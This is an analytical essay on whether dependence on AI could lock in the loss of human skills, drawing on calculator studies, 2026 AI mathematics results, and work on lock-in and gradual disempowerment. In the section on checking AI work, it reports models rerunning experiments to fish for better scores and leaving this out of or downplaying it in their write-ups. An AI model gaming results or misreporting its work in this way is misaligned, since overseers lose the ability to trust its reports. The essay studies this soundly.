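In Plato's *Phaedrus*, written about 2,400 years ago, an Egyptian king warns the inventor of writing that it will make people forgetful and give them only the appearance of wisdom. The king was partly right about memory. In the 1930s the scholar Milman Parry recorded Avdo Međedović, a Bosniak singer who could not read or write, performing a song of more than 12,000 lines. Few people in literate societies could do anything similar.

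That loss has lasted, but by most measures it hasn't left literate societies in a poor local optimum. Writing let people keep far more knowledge than anyone could memorise, and let strangers check and extend it. AI could turn out the same way if it adds more to what people can know and do than it takes away.

Research on school calculators is also mostly reassuring. In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined the results of 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was fourth grade (about age nine or ten), where sustained use seemed to hold back average pupils. Aimee Ellington's 2003 review of 54 studies found that pupils who used calculators in lessons did no worse on tests that banned them and did better on tests that allowed them.

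Schools kept teaching arithmetic, and teachers could take calculators away during tests. AI makes this harder because it can also do the homework and write the explanation meant to show whether a pupil understood. These studies don't show what would have happened if schools had stopped teaching arithmetic.

### What would worldwide AI use leave in place?

Anyone trying to recover a lost skill today would have far better records than any earlier society had, including videos of experts at work. But records often leave out the reasons behind a method. Galbraith and Kay examined about 600 documents from Sholes, his partner and their associates, and found only a few minor references to QWERTY's design. They think the partners kept the rule behind it secret. Millions of people used the keyboard every day, yet according to Galbraith and Kay, nobody could describe exactly how it prevented jams until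 2013. A society could likewise keep its AI-designed machines and their manuals without knowing why the machines work.

Living experts can fill some of these gaps. If a profession stopped training beginners today, its youngest members would retire in about 40 years, which leaves much more time than an epidemic does. AI could also preserve expertise after the last human expert had gone and teach it to anyone who wanted to learn, an advantage that none of the earlier cases had. But if people needed the skill because AI had failed, this would help only if they had kept a separate AI system that still worked.

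Worldwide AI use would probably do the most damage to the supply of outsiders with different skills. The internet makes isolation like Tasmania's very unlikely, so a better method can spread within days. But the visitors from Baffin Island were useful because they still had skills that the Polar Inuit had lost. If every country and profession relied on similar AI systems, people might have plenty of contact but no different skills to share. Groups that restrict AI for their own reasons, such as competitive programmers, could help preserve some skills. Lambiotte's model suggests that others will follow the remaining non-users only if the non-users are visibly doing well.

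People also need a reason to recover what they have lost. The Navy could point to a specific danger, while most typists would gain very little from a new keyboard. With AI, people may not notice the loss as long as the systems work well. They may even stop wanting what they have lost. According to Henrich, Tasmanians were amazed at how many fish the Europeans caught, but they were disgusted by the thought of eating them and repeatedly refused offers of fish. If their ancestors had relied on fishing, the Tasmanians had lost the desire for fish as well as the ability to catch them.

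## If AI explores better than people, does lost human ability matter?

The case for lock-in assumes that if people explore less, society does too. But a discovery is worth the same whoever makes it. If AI tries more options than people used to, people could lose most of their skills without society getting stuck. AI might even move society out of local optima where human habits had kept it.

In the earlier example, where one starting point in a thousand was good, a thousand independent climbers all missed the best position 37 per cent of the time. Ten thousand independent AI attempts would all miss it less than one time in 20,000.

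AI also makes failed attempts cheap. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems in mathematics, after giving an unreleased model about 4,000. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts used as much computing, the whole search cost between $400,000 and $4 million. No mathematician could attempt 4,000 major problems, or expect to keep a job after failing at more than 3,600 of them. AI can therefore risk far more failures than people can, like simulated annealing run at a much higher temperature.

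### The evidence from mathematics

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 fell in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 together, and the previous record for a single year was four.

Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This counts against what a sceptic could say earlier in 2026, that AI was good only at finding counterexamples to statements people had been trying to prove and at applying known techniques in new ways. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorted AI's results into those two groups. Finding a counterexample can be a matter of trying many candidates, whereas a general proof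 needs an argument that covers every case.

The point about known techniques is harder to dismiss, but it applies to people too. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer repeats the common view that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. The AI used one of Sauer's own tricks, which replaces a geometric shape with an object from another branch of mathematics, in its solutions to two problems with no obvious connection. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative", but they depended on a trick that people had developed, so they don't show how well AI would do if people stopped inventing new ones.

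A result about the Riemann zeta function is a better test of whether AI can open a new direction. The zeros of this function determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they are all on its centre line. Mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver of the strip. In a 199-page paper, OpenAI's model proved that the outer eighth on either side contains no zeros. So the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most about x^(7/8). For x = 10^16, that is about 100 trillion, while the Riemann hypothesis would give about 100 million.

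The mathematician Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined a proof of this result that didn't also prove the Riemann hypothesis. People had therefore not been looking for one. The proof introduced a new sieve, a method for counting primes, and four other papers in the same release cite the result. Leech and colleagues also point to follow-up work. But they quote a commentator who saw "nothing much" original in it, and the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis itself with the help of internal Claude models. The new sieve may therefore matter more in the long run than the strip.

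Another result from October looks more like an escape from a local optimum. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether any algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. They were stuck because nobody could define the whole numbers within the fractions in a suitable way. The AI's proof doesn't use such a definition.

### Where AI still explores badly

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on everyday tasks from Epoch AI, a group that studies progress in AI. None of the models met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, struggled to pick out the key findings and relied on their first attempts,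 which can leave a researcher stuck at a local optimum.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example from an earlier round. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. Astra then treated these failures as an important finding about what the models could do.

Owen and Bye (2026) tested exploration more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They gave two AI models 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a new way of training AI. The target was to match the improvement from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently by copying earlier methods, achieved 15 per cent of the human gain after Owen and Bye adjusted for its slower training.

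The comparison disadvantages the AI, because Owen and Bye chose a human idea that had already succeeded. Most human teams with the same computing time might have found nothing either. The test also covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier.

### Why theorems may be a special case

A computer can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so AI can try thousands of arguments and quickly find out which ones work. Developers can also train AI on these problems, because a program can score every attempt.

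Few other searches are like this. A government may have to wait twenty years to learn whether a school reform worked, and people may still disagree about what it was meant to achieve. The value of a new question in mathematics also depends on what others later do with it. djbinder's count measures how well AI answers questions that people had already asked, and nobody has a similar count for new questions.

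AI could therefore increase the total amount of exploration and still leave society stuck. If people who rely on AI no longer try alternatives in any part of life, while AI explores mainly where a program can score the result, we would get more theorems but perhaps fewer new ways to teach children or run a town.

### Must people choose the goals?

AI can find proofs, but someone has to decide which ones are worth finding. In reactions collected by Proofs and Prompts, Henry Wilton describes open problems as a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or even centuries, and Nicholas Williams points out that mathematicians also work out what the good conjectures should be. Choosing problems well may require understanding the mathematics behind them. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 results could do all sorts of new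 things with them.

The best counterargument is that people can choose a goal without being able to reach it. A family can decide what kind of house it wants without knowing how to build one. AI can also propose goals. Hong and colleagues found that it could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. Aaronson also allows an exception to the case for human understanding if people are happy to let AI understand and apply the ideas too.

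The argument that AI can explore in people's place is stronger for research than for decisions about how to live. People often learn what they want by trying it. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society needs different "experiments of living" because people can't know in advance which ways of life are worth adopting. AI might predict how someone would like living in a commune or working three days a week, but somebody has to live that way to test the prediction. This gives people a reason to keep their judgement and willingness to experiment, though not much reason to keep the ability to write code.

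### Would a few AI systems all search alike?

The calculation with ten thousand attempts assumed that they were independent. If AI made 100,000 attempts from only 500 different starting points, all of them would miss the best position 61 per cent of the time, more often than the thousand people would. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all of OpenAI's 372 results came from a single agent working from a single prompt. All of them came from one model, so any blind spot it had would have been repeated 4,000 times.

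People share blind spots too, and varying what an AI does is probably easier than retraining a profession. Mabrok proposes AI reviewers that would challenge the basic assumptions of a research proposal, and systems that would translate results from one mathematical language into another. A difficulty that disappeared in translation would have come from the language, not from nature.

The argument that AI could explore better than people seems strong to me, but someone still has to ask it for varied answers. A user who wants a good answer now has little reason to ask for ten worse ones, and the benefit of finding something better goes mostly to others. March identified the same problem in organisations.

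### Who could check the AI's work?

AI makes mistakes and doesn't always disclose them. In Owen and Bye's experiment, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while GPT-5.6 Sol left them out. Someone who couldn't do this kind of research would have had trouble noticing this. OpenAI has also withdrawn three of its mathematical proofs and repaired 14 others.

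But checking can take far less skill than discovery. The paper on the zeta function is 199 pages long, but its formal statement takes nine lines. Lean checks the proof, so a person only has to confirm that those nine lines mean what they should. When Leech and colleagues wrote, 42 per cent of the results had a complete proof of this kind. Lean could contain an error, and one party to a wager in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* predicts that within a year a false proof will get past both AI and human scrutiny.

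People can also know that a proof is correct without understanding it. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University on a senior colleague who tried to read the AI's solution to a favourite problem. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) reports that by November mathematicians were racing to simplify AI proofs.

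When Lean can't check an AI's work, another AI could review it. But Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so an AI reviewer may share the faults of the AI whose work it reviews. At present, this is a good reason to keep people who can do the work themselves.

### Is human skill worth keeping as insurance?

Even an excellent AI can stop working, or its owner can withhold it. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its 372 results and did not release the model, so other mathematicians couldn't use it on their own problems.

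Keeping a skill as insurance against AI failure is worthwhile only if the expected benefit exceeds the effort of practicing it. Suppose that practice takes one unit of effort a year, and that each year there is a 1-in-50 chance that AI fails and people need the skill. The skill would have to save more than 50 units when AI fails. If a backup AI system would work in nine out of ten such failures, the skill would have to save more than 500 units when the backup fails too.

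Backup AI is therefore the best counter to this argument. A stored copy of a model keeps its abilities, while people retire and lose skills they rarely use. People may also be unable to replace a very capable AI. A doctor can take over from an AI that reads X-rays, but no group of people could take over from one whose work they had never been able to do.

A backup is less useful if the same power failure or cyberattack disables both it and the main system. The case for keeping human skills as insurance is therefore strongest for those people would need if no computers worked, such as treating injuries, growing food and restarting a power grid. This reasoning would not justify training thousands of people to prove theorems.

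### Is using an ability good in itself?

In *On Liberty*, Mill imagined machines in human form that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles and try legal cases. He argued that replacing people with them would still be a considerable loss, because it matters what kind of people we are as well as what gets done. He also thought that mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use. But his example is about replacing people, and someone who lets AI do their work may use their powers elsewhere.

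John Rawls made a more modest claim in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), that people generally enjoy using their developed abilities, and enjoy it more as those abilities become more complex. He offered this as a fact about human motivation, and accepted that counting blades of grass could be a good life for someone who enjoyed nothing else. On this view, people who lose a skill and don't miss it may have lost nothing important.

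Other philosophers have defended giving skills up. In *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911), Alfred North Whitehead wrote that civilisation advances by extending "the number of important operations which we can perform without thinking about them". He compared thinking to cavalry charges, which are limited in number and should be saved for decisive moments. This is a good reason to let a machine do long division, but a weaker reason to let one decide what to study, because that choice is the kind of moment he wanted to save thought for.

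John Danaher goes further in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), which argues that people should welcome the end of most work. He accepts that automation could cut the connection between what people do and what happens in the world, but thinks they could still flourish in a "utopia of games", where they develop skills for their own sake. The idea comes from Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In the utopia of Suits's *The Grasshopper* (1978), computers hold the answer to every scientific question, but a scientist could choose to work out an answer without looking it up.

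Suits was not sure people would be satisfied with this. Near the end of the book, the Grasshopper imagines them deciding that a life of games is hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than those built by machines, and that solved scientific problems need solving again.

Mathematicians may soon find out whether Suits was right to worry. djbinder notes that Go players can keep competing with each other however strong the machines become, whereas a theorem stays proven. In the reactions to OpenAI's release, Williams says the end of problem-solving as a distinguishing skill is sad for people who enjoy it. Henry Bradford worries that bright young people may no longer have a reason to spend years learning mathematics. Someone can play Go as a hobby with one willing opponent, but a mathematician needs teachers, colleagues and usually a salary, so an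 individual who values mathematical ability may be unable to preserve it alone.

### If AI becomes better at everything

Even if AI surpassed people at every task, including asking questions and predicting what people will want, it could still fail, or its owners could withhold it.

| Reason to keep human ability | Does it still hold? | Which abilities it supports |
|---|---|---|
| People must choose the goals | Yes for how people live, but only weakly for research | Judgement, and trying different ways of life |
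| AI systems may search alike | Only if nobody asks them to vary their search | Few, since AI could supply the variety |
| People must check AI | The need remains, but people could meet less of it | Reading formal statements and judging results |
| Skill is insurance | Yes, for failures that people could cope with | Basic skills that work without computers |
| Using an ability is good in itself | Yes, for people who value it | Whatever they value doing |

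More capable AI would change checking the most, because it would be better at hiding its mistakes. People would need to check it more just as they became less able to. Keeping up old skills wouldn't solve this, so people would need AI systems whose work they could check without being as capable themselves, as they can with nine lines of Lean code.

The value of using an ability doesn't depend on being the best at it, since people still run races although cars are faster. A society with an AI that explores better than people might discover everything it wanted to know, leaving no room to improve on that measure. It could still be stuck in a poor local optimum if its members would rather live in a society where people could do more for themselves, but none of them could bring that about alone.

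## Could the condition last for centuries?

People who depend on AI might stay dependent for decades, for as long as the AI keeps working, or indefinitely, and each of these durations would have a different cause.

Training and institutions can take decades to adapt. Suppose medical schools let students rely on AI from 2026 to 2036 and then went back to teaching them to diagnose without it. The last doctors from those ten years would retire in the 2070s. The adjustment would be long but temporary, because nothing would stop the schools from changing course.

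Dependence on AI could last much longer if people never had a reason to relearn the skills they had lost. Most people in rich countries can't grow their own food, and won't learn to unless the shops are empty. Similar dependence on AI would last as long as somebody kept the AI running, which could be centuries.

For dependence to last indefinitely, something would have to keep each generation from ending it, even when people wanted to stop or the AI no longer served them well.

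### How could anything last that long?

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that events in our lifetimes could shape civilisation for as long as it exists. He is answering the objection that the effects of what we do now will fade over time, unless we cause extinction. He calls an effect persistently path-dependent if history could easily have gone another way, if the effect will last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and if it predictably changes how good we should expect the future to be.

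MacAskill favors a definition of lock-in by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of the world becomes locked in when its long-run outcome goes from notably uncertain to much less uncertain. He prefers this to defining lock-in as a state that society can't escape, which would leave out rulers who could change things but never will. Under the definition he prefers, reliance on AI would be locked in if everyone could give it up but predictably never would.

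MacAskill's main example uses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any intellectual work. A dominant power could build an AGI to enforce a constitution, put it in charge of the police and army, and store copies in many places. It could then reload the original to check whether the working system had drifted from its goals. MacAskill likens this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

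Rulers wouldn't need all this at the start. If they were secure for 10 years, they could use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure the next 40, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose they have a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period. If every period lasts 10 years, their chance of lasting 150 years is about 21 per cent. If each period is twice as long as the last, four of them cover 150 years, and the chance is about 66 per cent. If the risk also halves from one period to the next, they have about an 81 per cent chance of lasting forever.

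No ruler is trying to prolong the loss of skill, although companies that sell AI may benefit from it. The loss becomes harder to reverse over the first few decades, as people who could teach the skill die, but after that it gets little harder because few of them are left.

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century. The expected fall would be the same if this century had a one-in-three chance of settling everything and otherwise settled nothing. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than extinction or AI takeover. The figure is his own judgement and doesn't come from a model. It covers good outcomes becoming locked in as well as bad ones, and it isn't an estimate of how long people would stay dependent on AI.

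### Which mechanisms would preserve dependence?

MacAskill thinks it matters much more whether values persist than whether a particular ruler or regime does. Most of the mechanisms he describes would affect human dependence on AI only indirectly.

| Mechanism | What it would mainly preserve | Effect on dependence |
|---|---|---|
| AGI that enforces a constitution | Rules | Could go either way, since the rules might require unaided practice or forbid it |
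| Very long lives | Rulers and their values | Could keep experts available as teachers, or keep people who never learned in charge |
| Choosing the preferences of one's children or one's future self | Values and beliefs | Would prolong it if people chose to be content with it |
| Worldwide concentration of power | The ruling group | Could remove independent societies that still had the skills |
| Technology that prevents disasters and surprises | Existing arrangements | Would remove many occasions for relearning |
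| Defence that is much easier than attack | Borders and shares of resources | Could protect societies that kept their skills |

A stable regime is therefore not enough. A dictator could rule for a thousand years and make every child learn long division.

The economist Robin Hanson also doubts that immortality would keep values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely but often change their values, and that software decays too. Reloading a stored original might prevent this drift, but only if whoever was in charge kept wanting to do it. Hanson adds that the safeguard MacAskill favours, a central power strong enough to limit competition between values, could itself cause lock-in.

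### Could people lose the power to change course?

Skill loss would be much harder to reverse if people also lost their influence over governments and companies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose this influence without any AI system seeking power. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did the work, generated the tax revenue and ran the army, a government would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. The paper compares such a government to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens.

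The paper describes "anticipatory disinvestment" in skills, in which people who expect AI to take over a job don't train for it and firms don't train them. The shortage of skilled people then makes AI more necessary. Countries and companies that keep people in these roles anyway may fall behind those that don't.

Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income can create a new problem, because people would depend on a government that no longer needs them. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a reply to critics, calls such proposals a shell game because each relies on another institution that is also losing its need for people.

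If this is right, there may be nobody left with both the power and a reason to organise a return. Practising skills wouldn't necessarily help, because people can keep every skill and still lose influence if AI does the same work for less.

But people can have influence without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work and have considerable political power in many democracies, though those democracies still depend on younger workers. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Institutions that people build while the economy still needs their work may therefore survive after it no longer does.

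### What do the critics say?

The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), sees no reason to think that AI systems would collude against people, since American and Chinese systems are unlikely to cooperate much. He expects "checks and balances forever". However, the argument requires only that many firms and governments separately find it worthwhile to replace people.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects that people would still own the companies and could tax whatever AI earned. A few people ending up with power would then be more likely than everyone losing it. Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans by AI that does what people intend is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't. The difference may not matter much for most people, though, because if a few hundred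 owners decided everything, everyone else could still be unable to change course.

Owners might also keep their titles but lose control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but he doesn't decide how to spend it. British kings noticed they were losing power, however, and some fought to keep it. Davidson similarly thinks a gradual problem would give people time to understand it and respond, with AI's help. He also tries to construct a plausible case in which everyone loses power and people don't respond, partly because they have come to prefer AI that plays down what they are losing.

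*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People also resist, as when English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers did the same in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers demanded rules on AI in 2023. Countries with different laws may also take different paths. But Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and expects people who earn their living from AI to defend it. Resistance makes a steady growth in dependence less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that people could reverse it.

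### What could bring people back?

Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, gives several reasons why no emperor or dictator has kept a society unchanged forever: rulers died, new generations replaced their subjects, disasters struck, rulers couldn't control everything, and outsiders attacked. Karnofsky thinks advanced technology could remove most of these sources of change, but admits this part of the argument is underdeveloped.

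New generations can end a custom because they have less invested in it. MacAskill cites Max Planck's idea that science usually progresses as older scientists die. But when people with a skill die, there can also be fewer people left to teach it. New generations would not revive the skill if they grew up so used to AI that they never wanted to learn it, or if their elders could choose what they prefer.

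Competition would favour societies that kept their skills, as long as skilled people still gave a country some advantage. If AI did better without people, competition would push every country towards dependence. Karnofsky considers competition the hardest source of change to remove, but suggests that it could end if one country gained a decisive lead, if the great powers agreed to leave each other alone, or if defence became much easier than attack. Even without competition, countries could copy each other, so dependence would last only if no country had kept the skills, or if the others couldn't or wouldn't learn from one that had.

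Written records are unlikely to disappear completely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that religions and political institutions can survive for centuries partly because people can copy scriptures and constitutions unchanged. People can copy textbooks just as exactly, so the technology that helps preserve a regime can also preserve the knowledge needed to do without that regime. Records would not be enough if only AI could understand them, or if experts had never written down some of what they knew.

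AI tutors could fill some of those gaps. Kulveit and colleagues themselves mention that AI can provide mentoring and teaching on a scale that human teachers can't. With a good enough tutor, people could relearn a skill even if no human expert was left, perhaps fast enough to pass the return threshold in Lambiotte's model. This would fail only if the tutors taught badly, their owners withheld them, or people ignored them. People may well ignore them, because a tutor makes relearning easier without giving anyone a reason to do it.

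A war, a cyberattack or a steep rise in prices could provide that reason. A partial failure would help most, because people could still learn from the AI systems that kept working. The failure would also have to last long enough for people to practise, and an afternoon's outage would be too short.

If AI became so reliable that shocks never happened, no shock would bring people back to the skills they had lost. But people would also never need those skills as insurance. Their dependence would then be a poor condition only if they valued the skills for other reasons, or if AI kept missing something better.

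To last for centuries, dependence would have to survive all five of these forces every year. Suppose each had a 1-in-500 chance per year of starting a successful return, independently of the others. Dependence would then have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting one century and a 5 per cent chance of lasting three. For dependence to have at least an even chance of lasting three centuries, the combined chance of a return could be no more than about 1 in 430 per year.

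However, the forces aren't really independent. A world government that controlled the schools and the AI could weaken several of them at once, and might then get better at suppressing the rest. In this way, MacAskill's mechanisms could make an otherwise temporary loss of skill permanent.

### What must be added to skill loss?

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), handing work to AI makes people permanently powerless only if they also lose every realistic means of restoring their influence. By the same test, a population that has forgotten a skill is not permanently stuck if it can still decide to relearn it and find a way to do so.

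Society could still correct the AI systems it relies on without everyone keeping the skills those systems replace. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) compares reliance on AI to representative democracy, in which citizens delegate lawmaking but must still be able to understand, criticise and replace their representatives. With AI, some people would need to be able to build the systems and others to interpret them. The people affected would need to be able to challenge the systems, and institutions would need to be able to revise them.

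The loss would become permanent only if people also became unable to relearn, unable to decide collectively to do so, or unwilling to try. Being unable to relearn seems unlikely while records and AI tutors survive. Being unable to decide collectively is more plausible, because it could result from concentrated power or from the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

People could become unwilling to leave the condition even if no ruler forced them to stay in it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the word "enfeeblement" for the danger that people will lose the knowledge needed to maintain their civilisation. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) argues that the greater danger is losing the skills people use to work out what matters to them and act on it together. Those skills would be especially hard to recover, because people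 would need them to recognise that they had lost something worth having. The experiments on fractions, programming and colonoscopy did not measure these skills.

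## What evidence would separate lock-in from temporary adjustment?

For the first few years, lock-in and temporary adjustment would look much the same, because in both cases people would use AI more and do worse without it. The difference would show only when conditions changed or enough time had passed.

| Event | If the loss is temporary | If people are locked in |
|---|---|---|
| People lose access to AI | Unaided skill returns to about its old level in the time that retraining takes | Skill stays low, or people go back to AI as soon as they can |
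| The price of AI rises | Use falls to what it was when AI last offered equally good value | Use stays well above that level |
| Schools train a new cohort | Its members reach the old standard once teaching has adapted | Its members fall short, because teachers and practice are scarce |
| A minority works unaided | They catch up, and others copy them | They fall behind and return to AI |
| Several years pass | The gap in skill narrows | The gap stays the same or widens |

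The first row can mislead. In Lambiotte's main model, people who stop using AI always relearn, and the population is trapped only because they give up too soon. If a government in that model took AI away from everyone for a year, skills would recover almost completely, even in a population that would never have stopped by choice. A good recovery would therefore count against Battu's kind of trap, in which relearning stalls, but not against Lambiotte's. Because taking AI away shows only whether people can go back, researchers also have to watch what people choose when AI becomes less attractive to find out whether they would.

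### An invented example

In an invented example, doctors at a clinic find growths in 30 per cent of bowel examinations when they work alone and in 36 per cent with AI. After two years of using AI, they find growths in only 24 per cent of examinations without it. The clinic then has them work without AI for six months.

If the rate climbs back to 29 per cent, the loss was mostly a temporary adjustment. If it has risen only from 24 to 25 per cent after six months, the loss has persisted, but the doctors may just be recovering slowly. If they recover the same share of the remaining loss each month, they would reach about 28 per cent after three years, while doctors who were stuck would still be at 25. The clinic therefore needs to measure the rate again much later.

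It also needs a comparison with a similar clinic that never used AI. If that clinic's rate fell from 30 to 28 per cent over the same two years, a change in patients probably explains two of the six percentage points.

Each clinic would need about 1,900 examinations at each measurement to reliably tell a rate of 25 per cent from one of 29, by the usual statistical formula. The Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues, the closest real case, had 1,521 in the phase after doctors stopped using AI. Results for individual doctors are much noisier. One experienced doctor's rate rose from 14 to 28 per cent between the first phase and the last, but the last figure came from only 47 examinations.

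Even if unaided detection stayed at 25 per cent forever, patients could be better off than before, because doctors using AI would still find growths in 36 per cent of examinations. The clinic's result is poor only if it could have done better than 36 per cent. Perhaps doctors who used AI but also kept up their unaided skill would reach 40 per cent. The clinic could find out by giving AI to all its doctors and randomly choosing half to practise regularly without it.

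Suppose a detection rate of 40 per cent is attainable, and that six months without AI would restore the doctors' skill. During those months they would find growths in about 27 per cent of examinations on average. If the clinic does 1,000 examinations in that time, it would miss growths in nearly 90 patients that it would have found with AI. It would then need about 13 months at 40 per cent to make up that number, and different patients would benefit. The clinic is in a local optimum if it accepts only changes that help immediately, but it could still leave without anyone else's cooperation. It would be in a collective trap if, for example, patients moved to other clinics during the months without AI and never came back.

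### Taking AI away at random

The most direct test of recovery would randomly withdraw AI from some people who have used it for years, then test everyone's unaided skill repeatedly for a year or more. Nobody seems to have done this. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which proposes a protocol for testing people after AI help, notes that the experiments on mathematics and programming don't establish a durable loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on deskilling in only one study, the Polish colonoscopy study.

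*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a four-week study, came closer. It tested how well people could tell true from false information before, during and after AI help in each session. Their accuracy just after the help fell from week to week, more steeply than their accuracy before it. Testing at both points is useful because a loss that disappeared by the start of the next session would suggest that people had briefly stopped trying, while one that remained would suggest that their skill had declined.

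*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) is a diary study of how knowledge workers felt when they went without language models. Diaries can show what people miss about AI, but a test is needed to measure what they can still do without it.

That test should include unfamiliar problems and record speed as well as accuracy, because people may still get the right answers but take longer. In the logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, people who had been able to buy cheap AI help were as accurate afterwards as everyone else, but they took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had never had AI.

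The evidence should also distinguish lost skill from bad judgement about AI. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a study of 758 knowledge workers in which people using AI were 19 per cent less likely to solve a problem chosen to be beyond the AI's abilities. They may have been as skilled as ever but trusted the AI's wrong answer, in which case taking the AI away would fix the problem immediately.

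### Comparing early and late adopters

Firms often introduce AI in stages, so teams still waiting for it can serve as a comparison for those that already have it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond used a staggered rollout to study customer-support workers.

The standard statistical method can go wrong here because it also uses early adopters as a comparison for later ones. Suppose team A gets AI in January 2026 and loses two points of skill every year. Team B gets it a year later and also loses two points in its first year. Someone who compares the two teams during 2027 sees both fall by two points and concludes that AI had no effect on team B. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* recommends newer methods that avoid this error.

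Researchers can also use staggered adoption to test whether people share less knowledge once they have AI. The knowledge-collapse model implies that public contributions should fall much further in some fields than in others. According to Kallel and El Louadi, an equal fall in every field, or no fall in any, would count against the theory.

But the comparison ends once every team has AI. This design can therefore show how far skill falls in the first few years, but it provides little evidence about whether the skill comes back.

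### Outages and bans

Italy banned ChatGPT for four weeks in April 2023, so users lost access whether or not they wanted to stop. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half for two business days and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for getting round internet restrictions during this time, so output may have recovered because people regained access to ChatGPT rather than because they managed without it. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, also remained available throughout, according to *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024).

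*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal over four months. Italian output fell by 6.4 per cent during the ban, which affected less experienced developers most. The paper also tested whether workarounds could explain these results and concluded that they made little difference.

Output can fall during a ban even if people have kept their skills. A carpenter whose electric saw breaks works more slowly but may be as good with a handsaw as before. To find a loss of skill, researchers would have to compare output during the ban with output before ChatGPT existed. In Italy that would probably reveal little, because ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began. The four-week ban was also too short for people to relearn much. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review, points out that researchers using natural experiments also often lack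 detailed data on how people perform individual tasks.

One result from the ban counts against the knowledge-collapse model. When Italians regained ChatGPT, their code reviews, bug reports and public discussions rose by 9.6 per cent. Kallel and El Louadi say the mechanism would fail outright if people systematically put the effort AI saves them into public contributions. Four weeks in 2023 can't establish that people do this, and the number of public questions on Stack Overflow has fallen sharply.

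### Comparing cohorts

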